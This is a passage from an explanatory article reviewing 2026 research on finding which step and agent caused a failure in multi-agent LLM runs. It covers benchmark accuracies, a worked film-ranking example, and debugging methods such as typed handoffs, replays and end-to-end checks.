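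The verdicts were more useful when added up over many runs. Across the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A team with many failed runs could use such totals to decide which agent to work on, even if it couldn't trust the verdict on any one run.

### Results from 2026

With a plain prompt, newer models do much better than older ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and three recent Claude models on part of Who&When. The models named the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones, though judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 long logs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the 126 short logs, and they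 named the exact step in 45% to 50% of them. That study cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called DuoTrace, which learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It ranks the steps of a failed run by how unusual they are, then passes the most unusual fifth and the steps directly connected to them to a model that identifies which step caused the failure. Adding the filter to CORRECT, an existing method, raised its accuracy at identifying the exact step from 41.9% to 50.0%.

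*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which earlier steps each step drew on. The model then lists suspicious steps, follows their effects along these links, and chooses the step where the failure began. With GLM-5.2 as the model, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs. Accuracy fell to 40.2% when the model had the same steps to choose from in the last stage but was not shown the links between errors and their consequences.

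The table shows how often each method found the exact step. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Zheng's smaller sample.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% | – |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| DeFA | – | – | 52.7% |

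DeFA and the DuoTrace combination each identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs. Long runs are still difficult, with DeFA finding the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 or more steps. FAMAS did best on the long logs, but it runs the task repeatedly and compares the runs, whereas the other methods in the table diagnose a failure from its log.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's results into Trace2Skill, a program that rewrites an agent's instructions based on its runs. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, agents given the resulting instructions scored 6 to 15 points higher than agents given instructions based on Trace2Skill's own analysis of failures.

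Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, but it is an easier test. It contains 12,326 runs, and according to Deng and colleagues, its makers planted the errors. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300. GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% by reading the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% on the original Who&When, so most of the improvement comes from the test. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The CatchBench team also planted faults in real runs, and in one of its two sets a simple rule could detect every fault from a mark left by the editing.

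### What counts as the right step

Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about which step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to scoring against a single correct step, because one failure can have several defensible explanations.

Omissions are especially hard to attribute to a step because no step contains a visibly wrong action. If an agent never looks up a customer's address, a judge could blame the step where it should have done so or the step where it gave up. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied runs with many omissions, using labels that blame the step where the agent gave up. In one set of retail tasks, always blaming the last step, without reading the run, was right 96% of the time. Explaining the labeling convention to a model judge raised its accuracy to 85% on one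 set of runs and 31% on another, but always blaming the last step was still more accurate on both.

Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models and found that these picked the failing step far more often than the models' own answers did. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifiers were right on 47.6% of short logs, and the model's answers on at most 14.3%. The researchers conclude that the models' internal activity contains information missing from their answers. But the classifiers were trained on the dataset's labels and the prompted models were not, so part of the gap may come from the classifiers learning where the labels usually fall.

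### A film that went missing

Deng and colleagues describe a real run from Who&When in which an omission surfaced three steps later. The agents had to count the films that appear in the top ten of two rankings.

| Step | What happened | What a reader of that step would see |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The web agent retrieved a table for the domestic ranking, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it | A correct table |
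| 16 | The assistant compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten | A plausible comparison |
| 19 | The system answered that the rankings share five films | A number, which should have been six |

The record is complete, and each step looks reasonable on its own. A reader who knows the correct answer is six still has to work out whether the web agent retrieved the wrong table, the assistant misread it, or the last step miscounted. The mistake becomes visible only when the reader compares step 16 with step 12. A reader who doesn't know which steps are connected has 171 pairs to compare in a 19-step log and 8,385 in a 130-step log. This may partly explain why accuracy falls so steeply on long logs and why DeFA's links help.

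The wrong number appeared at step 19, but that step correctly processed the comparison it received, so a better prompt for it would not have prevented the error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a failure with explaining it.

### Making the step easier to find

A typed handoff, in which each field has a fixed name and format, would have helped here if it had the right fields. The faulty list would probably have passed a check that step 16 returned ten titles. But if the assistant had been required to give each film's rank and the number of the step that supplied it, code could have looked up tenth place in the table from step 12, found *Demon Slayer* where the list had *Wonder Woman 1984*, and stopped the run at step 16. The handoff would also have recorded the link between the two steps, which DeFA has to infer from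 the text.

*Maat* (2026) describes checks of this sort for multi-agent systems. Code checks whether every required field is present, which can expose withheld information. It also checks whether names and other details stay consistent from one handoff to the next, which can expose ignored input. The paper describes the link between these checks and Cemri's failure types as conceptual and doesn't claim to have solved the problems.

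When testing with a question whose answer is known, a developer can also store the correct result of each step, in this case the table, the two lists of ten films and the final count. The first mismatch then occurs at step 16. This works well for a fixed chain, where every run has the same steps. An agent that chooses its own path may reach the right answer without producing the stored lists, so it is safer to store a few facts that any good run must establish.

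Neither method proves that a mistake caused the failure, since a later agent might have corrected it, or another mistake might have made the answer wrong anyway. A developer can test this with a replay, by restoring the saved state from just before step 16, replacing the assistant's list with the correct one, and letting the later agents continue. If the system now answers six, the mistake was decisive in that rerun. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) likewise calls, in its title, for running the alternative before blaming an agent's history.

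A single replay can mislead because models don't always give the same output twice. The developer should also rerun from the same point without the correction. Suppose those reruns succeed half the time, because the assistant often reads the table correctly on a second try. One success with the corrected list would then be weak evidence that the correction mattered, but five successes in five attempts would happen only about 3% of the time if the correction made no difference.

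Restarting this run from a saved state repeats only four of its 19 steps. The software has to save tool results as well as messages, because a web page may have changed since the first run. Steps that send emails or move money have to run against a test system.

### Checking the whole result

The combined result can be unacceptable even when every step passes its own check, so it needs to be checked too. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain in which the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The chain ended with a confident but wrong probability.

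Better checks on individual steps aren't always enough to prevent a failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed. In the refund example, suppose one worker handles damaged goods and another handles lost parcels, and a confusing email leads both to approve $60 for order 4417. Each refund is below the $100 cap and no larger than the price of the order, but together they return $120 on a $60 purchase. Code that adds up the refunds for each order would block the second payment. To find out why both workers claimed the same order, the shop would still have to read the orchestrator's assignments, correct the one that looks wrong and replay the run from there.
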